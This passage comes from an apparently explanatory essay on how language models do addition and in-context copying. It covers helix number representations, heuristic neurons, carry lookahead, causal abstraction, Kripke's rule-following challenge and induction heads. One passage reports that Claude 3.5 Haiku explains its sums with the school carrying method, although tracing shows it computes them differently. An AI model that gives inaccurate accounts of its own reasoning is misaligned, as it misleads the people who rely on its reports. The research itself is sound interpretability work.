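Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They say it isn't memorisation, because a lookup table would need a separate entry for each of the 90,601 pairs of numbers, while the neuron in layer 24 covers about 4,200 pairs. They also say it isn't an algorithm, because the rules work independently, in no particular order, and together still get some problems wrong. They leave aside whether a large enough collection of rules could count as an algorithm. Their conclusion is close to the narrow-procedures view.

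Ablations support the view that models do arithmetic by combining many rules, each carried out by a group of neurons. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, more than on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further because several other rules still favoured the right answer. Switching off the neurons for all the rules that apply to a problem did much more damage than switching off the same number of other important neurons. About 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were specific to that operation.

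Problems that the model got wrong had more neurons with matching rules, on average, than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of rules. But together, these neurons boosted the right answer slightly less on the problems it got wrong. Some neurons miss cases that their rule should cover. For example, a neuron for even numbers might stay inactive for 226.

The rules also developed differently from the angle method in the small networks. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia saved during training and found that the final set of rules built up gradually, with no sudden switch from another method. But they started with the first copy that was reasonably good at arithmetic, so the model could have relied on stored sums earlier in training.

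### Numbers arranged on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent. Nikankin and colleagues had measured GPT-J's accuracy on addition at only 23 per cent, but they used larger numbers and did not include the instructions that Kantamneni and Tegmark added to their prompts.

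The researchers recorded GPT-J's activity for each number from 0 to 360 and looked for waves, as Nanda and colleagues had done with the small network. Part of the activity repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and another part rose steadily with the size of the number. They also included a wave that repeats every 100 numbers, because it was strong and because people write numbers in base 10. In their model, nine values describe each number a:

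a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and the linear term *a* places it on a line. Together, the circle and the line form a helix, the shape of a screw thread.

The model adds numbers by adding angles, as on the dials of the 113-hour clock. For 36 + 59, the circle for T = 10 has 36 at position 6 and 59 at position 9. These add to 15, which is the same position as 5, so the answer ends in 5. The circle for T = 2 shows that the answer is odd, and the circle for T = 5 shows that it is a multiple of 5. On the circle for T = 100, 36 hundredths of a turn plus 59 hundredths gives 95 hundredths. Since 95 and 195 have the same position on all of these circles, the model needs the line to tell them apart.

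To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activity for that number with the helix values for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by up to 7.21. Inserting the model's real activity for the right number raised it by up to 8.34, so the helix's nine values recovered most of the effect. A general-purpose statistical summary of the same size raised it by up to 6.13, and a smooth curve without circles by up to 3.09. Removing the helix from the model's activity did about as much harm as removing all the information at that position.

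The researchers then traced the sum through GPT-J. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices of the two numbers to the last position. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 produce the helix of the answer, and those from 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. One per cent of the neurons was enough to get 80 per cent of the test sums right. When they replaced the inputs of these neurons with formulas made of waves, the model kept about three quarters of its performance.

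The evidence is weakest for the middle step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but they couldn't isolate this calculation. The helix of the answer also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by 5, the general-purpose summary worked better than the helix, so the models probably store other information about numbers too.

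### Rough size and last digit in Claude

Anthropic researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in 2024, by training a second network to imitate its MLP layers. The second network's units, called *features*, are easier to interpret, and the researchers traced which features influenced which others when the model computed 36 + 59.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two main paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model has in effect memorised the sums of single digits, like the 10×10 grid in Levesque's Book B, but it combines them with an estimate instead of carrying a 1.

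When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. When they traced how it had produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same paths as before. The model learned to write explanations by imitating the ones in its training text, and that doesn't give it access to how it produces sums.

When the researchers suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the feature for a second number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92. The paths therefore capture a good part of the method but not all. The imitation network doesn't reproduce the model's activity perfectly, and this type of tracing can't show how attention heads choose what to copy.

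The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text with no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to produce the year of publication. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The stored sum is a narrow rule, but the model uses it in many different contexts, which is hard to explain if the model only retrieves similar text.

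### Where the accounts agree and conflict

The helix and the bag of heuristics partly describe the same thing at different levels. The helix is how a model represents numbers, and the heuristics are what individual neurons do with that representation. A neuron that responds to one place on the circle for T = 10 is active at every tenth number, so Nikankin and colleagues would list it as a rule for a particular last digit. A neuron that responds to part of the line, or of the circle for T = 100, is active for a run of neighbouring numbers, so they would list it as a range rule. Claude's two paths are divided similarly, with one for the last digit, matching the small circles, and one for the rough size, matching the line and large circle.

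The ablations fit the reading that a model can have both a shared representation and specialised neurons that use it. Removing the helix damages the model's additions in general, as the general-procedure view predicts for a shared part. Removing the neurons for one rule mainly damages the sums that rule covers, as the narrow-procedures view predicts.

Researchers disagree about how the model gets from two numbers to their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a single operation, rotation, while Nikankin and colleagues describe a combination of unrelated rules. Isolating the middle step would settle this, but nobody has done so. Some neurons also don't fit the four circles. Nikankin and colleagues found rules for remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, though these may serve operations other than addition. In Claude, some features favour answers that begin with particular digits, such as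 95, a pattern that a few waves can't easily describe.

Different models may also add in different ways. The detailed evidence for rotation comes from GPT-J, and that for separate rules comes from Llama 3 8B, whose close relative relied less on the helix of the answer than GPT-J did. Such a difference would not be surprising, because small networks with different designs learned different methods for the same clock arithmetic. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

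None of the three groups found that the models relied on a store of complete sums. But their tests used short numbers, and internet text contains many sums of that size. Longer numbers are a stricter test because they have too many possible sums to store.

### Carries in longer sums

The school method works from right to left, so each carry is available before the next column is added, while language models write from left to right. To write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, a model must already have accounted for the carry from the units, which makes the tens produce another.

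Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models take a shortcut and look only one column ahead for a carry. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so the hundreds receive a carry whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, and a model that looks only one column ahead has to guess the hundreds digit.

The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that read information from a network's activity, on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time. While the models were writing the first digit of a three-digit answer, the probes could read the second digit fairly well but got the third right less than 24 per cent of the time. The researchers also compared sums by type of carry. The models did well on the first digit when the tens digits added up to less or more than 9, but did poorly when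 they added up to exactly 9, whether or not there was a carry from the units.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model using this shortcut would get the first digit right in 97.4 per cent of sums of two three-digit numbers. Without an example in the prompt, Gemma scored 97.1 per cent and Mistral 94.6. But the calculation treats all 19 possible column totals as equally likely, and with random digits a total of 9 comes up one time in ten. The expected score is therefore about 95 per cent, and Gemma must have done better than guessing in some of the sums where the column total is 9. The sorted sums are better evidence for the shortcut than the match between Gemma's score and the 97.4 per cent estimate.

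Adding more numbers makes the shortcut less reliable, because the carries can be larger and more column totals leave the carry uncertain. With four numbers, the predicted accuracy for the first digit falls to 88 per cent. When the researchers increased the count to 11 numbers, the actual accuracy of both models fell roughly as predicted, though it was somewhat lower than predicted for the largest counts.

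Llama 3 8B writes three digits at a time, so the same problem appears between its tokens. It correctly added 111,721 + 111,435, where the hundreds digits alone produce the carry into the thousands. But it often got the thousands digit wrong in sums like 111,382 + 111,634, where the hundreds digits add up to 9 and the carry starts in the tens.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed explanation, based on testing a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Their account replaces the carry, a whole number, with a continuous quantity. For a given column, this quantity is the total of the column to its right divided by 10, plus the total of the next column divided by 100, and so on. The true carry is this quantity rounded down. For the hundreds in 147 + 293, it is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40, so the carry is 1. For the hundreds in 147 + 255,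 it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, which is only just enough for a carry of 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this quantity with some random error, typically about 0.05. An error of that size makes no difference when the quantity is 1.40, but when it is 1.02, the estimate would fall below 1 about a third of the time, and the answer would start with 3 instead of 4. Their theory therefore predicts digits that are off by one, mostly when the quantity is close to a whole number. The model's mistakes followed this pattern, and the curve predicted by the theory explained 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate.

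The theory also explains why models seem to look so few columns ahead. Each column contributes a tenth as much as the one to its left, so the contributions soon become smaller than the error. But the theory predicts a gradual loss of accuracy, whereas Baeumel and colleagues predict a sharp cut-off after one column. A gradual loss would fit Gemma's better-than-guessing score on the difficult cases.

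Two further experiments suggest that the carry is the main source of mistakes. In the first, the researchers pushed the model's activity in the direction that separates a carry of 1 from a carry of 2, and the digit it wrote changed accordingly. Smaller pushes were enough when the model had already made a carry mistake. In the second, they used probes to estimate the column total and the carry from the model's activity, then calculated each digit from those estimates. The calculated digits were correct 86.7 per cent of the time, close to the model's own 86.3 per cent. Substituting the true carry for the estimated one raised the figure to 96.0 per cent, while substituting the true column total raised it only to 90.5 per cent.

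A lookup table can't explain these results, because there are about 10^30 ways to choose three ten-digit numbers, far more than any model could store. Qwen3-4B adds the digits in a column almost without error, and this part of its method works like a general procedure. Its estimate of the carry is approximate, so the method as a whole is less reliable than the one taught in school.

Transformers don't inevitably make such mistakes. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a transformer only to add and verified its entire method, including the rare cases. General-purpose models instead learn addition from the sums in their training text, where long chains of carries are uncommon.

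*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama also uses base-10 addition to reason about things that repeat in a cycle. The small networks instead learned dials that matched the size of their clock. For a language model, adapting its existing method for ordinary sums may be easier than learning a separate method for each cycle.

All the carry experiments used fairly small models that wrote the answer immediately. Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether larger models look further ahead. A model in reasoning mode can avoid the problem by writing out the columns from right to left, so each carry is already in the text when the model needs it.

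## When it is right to say that a network runs an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues deny that the many small rules in Llama 3 together form an algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe similar activity in GPT-J as one operation, rotation. This dispute is partly about words, because the definition of a general procedure doesn't settle what must be true inside a network before we can say it runs one.

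### A task small enough for a complete table

The network that adds on the 113-hour clock has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a table with 12,769 entries would match its answer on every one. Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models* that a lookup table can reproduce any finite function, whatever method another system uses to compute it. Levesque's pamphlet for adding twenty ten-digit numbers also covers a finite set of problems, and his enormous Book A gives the same answers to all of them. But the pamphlet is not a table, so the difference must lie in how each produces its answers.

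Success or failure at a task doesn't by itself show which method was used. Yetman gives the example of a driver, Maha, whose partner asks her to fetch their children from school. She has never driven there from where she is. If she gets there, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or had a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. If she doesn't get there, she may still have a good map and have come to a closed road. Millière and Buckner make the same point about language models. A high score may come from memorised patterns, and some errors may reflect a temporary limitation rather than a missing ability.

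Experiments can detect internal differences between the clock network and the table. The network works out the position of the pointer for the sum before it scores any answer, which the table does not do. The network also uses the same parts for many sums. Deleting one entry from the table affects one sum, but deleting the network's cosines and sines for the number 5 would affect all 225 sums that include a 5.

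The way a network learned is weaker evidence of whether it runs an algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' network can't have stored the answers left out of its training. But Varma and colleagues trained some networks on all 12,769 sums, which left no unseen sums to test. Someone could also run the angle method on every pair and store the results in a table, but answering from the table would still be lookup.

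Yetman uses tests on unfamiliar inputs, including the Othello experiment, to argue that language models don't always act as lookup tables. In another of these tests, by Patel and Pavlick, a model saw sixty examples that paired colour names with numerical colour codes, then had to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. Its top three guesses included the right name 34 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent when the researchers had paired names and codes at random. When they rotated the whole colour space, which changed every pairing but kept the relations between colours, the model scored 36 per cent, even though memorised pairings should not have helped.

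Defenders of the retrieval view can answer that models look up similar entries, not identical ones. Yetman imagines a translator that groups English words by the pairs of letters they contain. It has never seen "kitty", but it returns *chaton* (French for "kitten") because both English words contain "ki", "it" and "tt". Yetman replies that such a system already represents features of words, so approximate retrieval is a way of using representations, not an alternative to them. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the system has a general procedure, since the same translator would also turn "kite" into *chaton*. Yetman's argument therefore refutes the claim that models are exact lookup tables, but does little to refute Kambhampati's view.

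### Which rule a network follows

In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a harder problem. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All your past answers fit both functions, so perhaps you should have said 5. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic wants a fact that makes it true that you meant plus and also justifies the answer 125.

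In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's challenge to language models. A model's training text is a finite history of use, and a held-out test adds only a finite number of further cases. They report that models add almost perfectly up to the longest numbers in their training, then collapse on longer ones. Many of the six published remedies they examined extended the range, but none removed the sudden drop. They argue that a model that had learned the rule should get worse gradually as it runs short of memory or precision.

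These models have in effect learned something like quus. Their collapse reflects what they learned, but Kripke's problem would remain even for a model that never failed, because that model would also have answered only finitely many questions.

The sceptic's argument is weaker for the clock network. Its domain is small enough for a complete table, so researchers can run every sum it accepts, leaving no untested inputs on which a quus-like rule could differ.

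For ordinary addition, looking inside a machine can help show whether it computes plus or quus. A machine that computed quus would need some part that responds when a number reaches 57, and researchers could look for that part and switch it off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a related point about meaning from the philosopher David Lewis. He held that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different, so addition is the more natural candidate for what a person meant. But the sceptic can redefine quus so that it departs from plus only beyond the largest numbers the machine can handle. The machine would then need no special part to compute quus, so inspecting it could not settle which of the two it computes.

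A further difficulty is that networks make mistakes, as when Qwen3-4B gets a carry wrong in adding ten-digit numbers, which it sometimes does. Its weights compute one definite function, wrong carries included, so we need a reason to say that it adds badly rather than that it computes some other function perfectly. The philosopher Jared Warren appeals to what a speaker would almost always answer in normal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant a quus-like function, and kept getting it wrong, could give the same answers.

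Kripke's own solution was that a community corrects its members' use of words. Barman and colleagues doubt that this helps with models, because at test time a model's outputs are compared only with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) offers a more modest answer. Strictly, a network that makes errors runs the procedure that includes those errors. But "addition with mistakes" may still be the better explanation, because it is simpler or because a larger system treats those outputs as errors and corrects them.

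Examining a network's internals can therefore show which steps it carries out, but the standard that makes some outputs mistakes comes from elsewhere. Identifying the steps is enough to support the claim that the network runs an algorithm, which is weaker than the claim that it follows a rule. Yetman distinguishes acting in conformity with a rule from acting in virtue of it, and holds that the latter requires representing the rule itself. The clock network represents numbers as angles, but nobody has found a part of it that represents the rule for addition. A pocket calculator also adds without containing any statement of what addition is.

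### Whether a vote of narrow rules is an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues don't call their heuristics an algorithm, partly because the rules work in no particular order. That reason is weak, since many ordinary algorithms have steps that can run in any order. The clock network also takes a vote among its five dials, in no particular order, and it counts as a general method because the dials together pick out the right answer for every pair.

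A collection of narrow rules can also add correctly. For example, adding two numbers from 0 to 99 gives an answer from 0 to 198. Ten rules each raise the scores of the answers with one last digit, and twenty rules each raise the scores of a run of ten answers, such as 90 to 99. If every rule is exact, only the right answer has its score raised twice. The thirty rules cover 10,000 sums, and each last-digit rule applies to 1,000 of them, so this is not a lookup table.

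If the range rules are slightly off, the vote gives wrong answers near the edges of the ranges. For 47 + 53, an estimate of 99 instead of 100 would activate the rule for 90 to 99, and combining that range with the last digit 0 would give 90. Such a collection of rules is better described as an approximate procedure, because its errors come from imprecise steps, not missing entries.

The more serious difference from the school method is that the collection of rules grows with the range of numbers. For numbers up to 999, the same design needs 210 rules and a table needs a million entries, while the school method still needs only its grid of single-digit sums and its carrying rule. Choi's test is whether the description stays the same size as the possible answers multiply. By that test, the vote is a procedure for a limited range rather than knowledge of addition in general, though it is far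 more compact than a table for that range.

How general a heuristic looks also depends on the data researchers test it on. Yetman describes how McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, a language model from 2018, tended to predict that one sentence implies a second when the second used only words from the first. This heuristic works on common test sets, but it would also mean that "the dog chased the cat" implies "the cat chased the dog". Yetman concludes that the heuristic can explain BERT's success on those test sets but is poor evidence that BERT understands language.

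Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, similarly recommend asking which mechanisms carry out a given task, rather than classifying language models as a whole, since a model can use several mechanisms at once. They reject the idea that language models approximate Block's list-searching machine, and describe a hierarchy of mechanisms that runs from stored fragments and shallow shortcuts up to compact circuits that replace memorised facts. Claude, for example, adds numbers by combining stored sums of single digits with a rough estimate of the total's size.

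### How much the analyst can choose

Even for one task, a researcher has to decide which parts of a network correspond to which steps of an algorithm. *Causal abstraction* tests that choice. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate values, proposes where the network holds each one, and swaps those values between two inputs. If the algorithm is a good description, the network's output should change in the same way as the algorithm's output does under the same swap.

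Geiger and colleagues discuss a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. If the input is two circles, then a star and a square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. To test whether a network runs this algorithm, a researcher replaces the internal state thought to hold the second pair's result with the state from an input whose second pair does match. If the network runs the algorithm, its answer should change to yes. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

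Networks usually spread such a value over many neurons, so researchers first apply an *alignment map*, a change of coordinates that gathers the value in one place. Most studies allow only rotations, and so assume that the network stores each value along straight directions.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without that restriction, some map gives a perfect match between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The proof makes a few other mild assumptions: the possible inputs can be listed, the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's values, each input produces a distinct state in every layer, and every output is reachable from every layer. Under these conditions, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input from the state, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose a new state that makes the network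 give the required answer, so the map carries out the algorithm that the researcher attributes to the network.

The experiments also tested networks that couldn't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. On the task with two pairs, flexible maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy in networks with random weights. Another task was completing a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". On this task, flexible maps reached 100 per cent accuracy in untrained language models, while rotations came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training.

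Researchers could therefore go back to rotations, but that brings back the assumption that networks represent variables along straight directions, which may be false. GPT-J, for example, represents numbers on a helix, which is partly circular. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

Geiger and colleagues compare this result to arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under loose enough mappings, ordinary physical objects run any program. They accept that a match under any map is a minimal form of running an algorithm, but say that it explains little unless it helps predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training. If a network really compares two pairs, the same internal state should still work when arrows replace the shapes, but a map fitted to one set of inputs need not work on others. Geiger and colleagues cite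 work by Huang and colleagues in which values located with rotations helped predict how models would do on altered versions of a task.

Even simple maps can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, looked for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B's sums of two-digit numbers. Rotations alone had failed to find one. Adding a small further adjustment to the map produced a value that behaved like a carry when swapped, so that 27 + 64 gave 81 instead of 91. But when they removed the part of the model's activity that held this value, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on the value, but not proof, because other parts of the model might have made up for the loss. The map had combined two directions in the activity that the model apparently doesn't combine. One separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the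 other moved the answer up or down by 10.

The same doubt applies to Wen and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-4B, because a push along a carry direction can change a digit even if the model never uses that direction. However, smaller pushes were enough to change the digit when the model had already made a carry mistake, which suggests that the direction is related to the model's own carries.

### The criteria that survive

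A claim that a network runs an algorithm has to cover the steps of the computation as well as the answers. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes that each step of the algorithm should match what the network's parts compute as closely as possible. Finding information about a step inside the network isn't enough, because the network may not use that information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples.

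A claim that a network runs an algorithm needs a map from the algorithm's steps to parts of the network. Swapping the value of a step inside the network should change the output as the algorithm predicts, including on inputs that were not used to find the step. Removing the part that carries out a step should do much more damage than removing a random part of the same size. The map should be simple enough to fail on an untrained copy of the network, since otherwise the map itself may be doing the computation. Each part should serve many inputs, so that the description is much shorter than a table of inputs and outputs. The claim should state the range of inputs it covers.

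The clock network meets these criteria well for its 12,769 sums, although the evidence comes from ablations and formulas, not swaps. The case is weaker for Llama 3 8B on numbers up to 300, because nobody has traced how it gets from the two numbers to their total. The carry in Llama 3.1 8B passes the swapping test but fails the removal test, so researchers shouldn't yet say that the model adds by carrying.

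## Induction heads: a copying rule that works on unseen text

One procedure that meets most of these criteria, at least in small models, copies text instead of adding numbers. Suppose each word in the string "kettle orbit seven mauve kettle" is one token. The best guess for the next word is "orbit", because it followed "kettle" last time. A model can't get this from its training text, because a random string of four tokens has almost certainly never appeared there. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10^18 such strings, while training texts run to trillions of tokens.

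Many transformers make the right prediction anyway. They contain attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it, so given "A B … A", they predict "B". Researchers at the AI company Anthropic named these heads *induction heads*.

### How two heads carry out the rule

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the mechanism in small transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers. It takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a *previous-token head*, marks each position with the identity of the token just before it.

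| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | kettle | orbit | seven | mauve | kettle |
| Mark | none | kettle | orbit | seven | mauve |

The induction head then works at position 5, where the current token is "kettle". It compares that token with the marks at the earlier positions and finds a match at position 2. The match falls one step past the earlier "kettle" because the head searches the marks rather than the tokens. It then copies the token at position 2, "orbit", by raising its score as the next token.

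The two steps need two layers because all the heads in a layer work at the same time on the same input. In the first layer, position 2 holds only "orbit", with nothing to show that "kettle" came before it. Some models get the same result with a different two-step method. In GPT-2, an earlier head appears to find the previous "kettle" and pass on its position number, and the induction head attends to the position after that.

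Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single layer can't do the task unless its size (heads × vector length × bits of precision) grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. Their proof uses a prompt that alternates labels and binary digits. One label is a question mark, and the prompt ends with another question mark, so the right answer is the digit that followed the first one. In a one-layer model, a head's attention to a digit can't depend on the label beside it. The digits therefore contribute the same summary to the final position whichever label is the question mark, and that summary has to preserve every digit, because any of them might be the answer. With two layers, the number of heads and the vector length can stay fixed, and the precision need only grow with the logarithm of the prompt's length.

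Elhage and colleagues could describe their one-layer models as tables. Each head stored associations between an earlier token, the current token and the next one, such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A head that raises the probability of both these phrases must also raise the incorrect "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it stores what to attend to separately from what to predict. In the two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found something "much more like a computer program running an algorithm". They tested the induction heads on random tokens repeated three times, so knowledge of English could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. Most of the other heads in the same model still worked roughly like the one-layer tables.

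### A sudden change early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 language models through training, the largest with 13 billion weights. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. The difference in loss was under 0.15 at first, rose to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token roughly one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

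Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a bump. One-layer models formed no induction heads, had no bump, and hardly improved with more context.

The changes in individual predictions fitted the copying rule, including the mistakes the rule would cause. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" after the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

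Two changes that happen together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the models' design. An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position to find a match. The researchers let each key include information about the preceding token, which a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. With this change, one-layer models predicted better with more context, as deeper models did, and deeper models developed this ability earlier in training.

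Olsson and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they removed the induction heads. In small models without MLP layers, this eliminated almost all the improvement from extra context. In small models with MLP layers, it did clear damage, but the MLP layers might contribute in ways that this test can't separate. They ran no ablations on their largest models, so their claim that induction heads cause most of the improvement there depended on the timing and on the resemblance to small models. The timing is less exact because they saved only about 15 copies of each large model during training. Other mechanisms that need two layers might also have formed in the same period, which they considered the most serious alternative.

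Later experiments on tiny networks confirm the causal explanation at that scale. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a two-layer network to 19 quantities. It reports that the three that make up an induction head grow as the loss falls, and that training only those three gives almost the same result.

The copying rule comes from the statistics of the training text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that when the heads form depends on how many passages the model sees per training step and how long they are, but not on model size, from 50 million to 7 billion weights. They also generated artificial text with the word-pair statistics of real English and varied how reliably pairs repeated. When a repeated word was followed by the same word as before only 10 per cent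 of the time, induction heads never formed. At 30 per cent they formed, provided such recurrences made up at least a tenth of the text. So a model learns to copy when copying predicts the next word often enough, but the learned rule also works on pairs that never occurred in training.

### Which heads matter for learning from examples

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much a longer passage helps a model predict the next token. Most people use the term to mean that a model can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". An induction head can't supply that answer, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt.

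Another set of heads, called function-vector heads, may explain this ability better. Research groups led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel found that a model's activity contains a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, which Todd's group called a *function vector*. For example, researchers can compute the vector for finding opposites by averaging the output of these heads over prompts that pair words with their opposites. When they add it to the model's activity on a prompt without examples, the model tends to answer with opposites.

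Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in twelve models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads of each kind had no members in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent. But function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads.

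This correlation had misled earlier researchers. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks taught by ten examples. But when Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads did little more harm than removing random heads in models with more than a billion weights. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the induction heads still did serious damage. Olsson's measure is how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, though the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies therefore came from using the same name for two abilities.

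Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, and that no head changed in the opposite direction. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that copying might help models learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the stepping-stone idea by removing most of the reward for copying. They trained a model with a billion weights and ignored its errors wherever the next token completed a pair that had already occurred in the passage, which excluded 31.7 per cent of tokens. The model was 66 per cent less accurate than a normally trained one at repeating random strings. Ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no such effect,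 at least over the first 5,000 training steps.

On 34 tasks like the one with capital cities, the two models scored about the same, 19.5 per cent for the new model and 20.6 for the normal one. When none of the examples shared the right answer, the new model scored higher, 22.1 per cent to 15.1, which suggests that the normal model got part of its score by copying answers from the examples. Function-vector heads still formed without the sudden early change, which counts against the idea that the change is a necessary stage. But Şahin and colleagues didn't remove induction entirely. The new model still had one strong induction head, compared with twelve in the normal model, and neither model did well on the tasks.

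Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations on models of about 3 billion weights and found the same division of labour. But the models that reused layers, either by copying them during training or by running them twice for each prediction, relied more on induction heads, even for learning from examples. In the model that copied its layers, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from just two early ones.

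*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a test of the model Gemma 2-2B on the pattern ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. Without examples, the model's accuracy was 1 per cent. Adding a function vector raised it to 86 per cent, and then switching off the heads that fetch items from the prompt lowered it to 13 per cent. In this task the vector supplies the rule, but the model still has to look up items in the prompt to apply it.

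### Retrieval from the prompt and retrieval from training

An induction head retrieves entries, as a lookup table does, but the entries are in the prompt, which the model receives after training. During training, the two heads learn only how to find an entry, so they work on text the model has never seen.

By the definitions used so far, an induction head is a general procedure that performs a lookup. Since one mechanism can both retrieve and compute, asking where the retrieved item came from is more useful than asking whether the model retrieves or computes. In the kettle string, the item came from the prompt, so there is no stored example to support the retrieval view.

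Kambhampati's phrase "n-gram models on steroids" describes the mechanism well. An induction head acts much like a 2-gram model that takes its counts from the prompt. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit of this kind can also match longer stretches of text and blend in evidence from shorter ones, as older language models did when a long context was too rare to give reliable counts. But an n-gram model built from the training text would be no use on random tokens.

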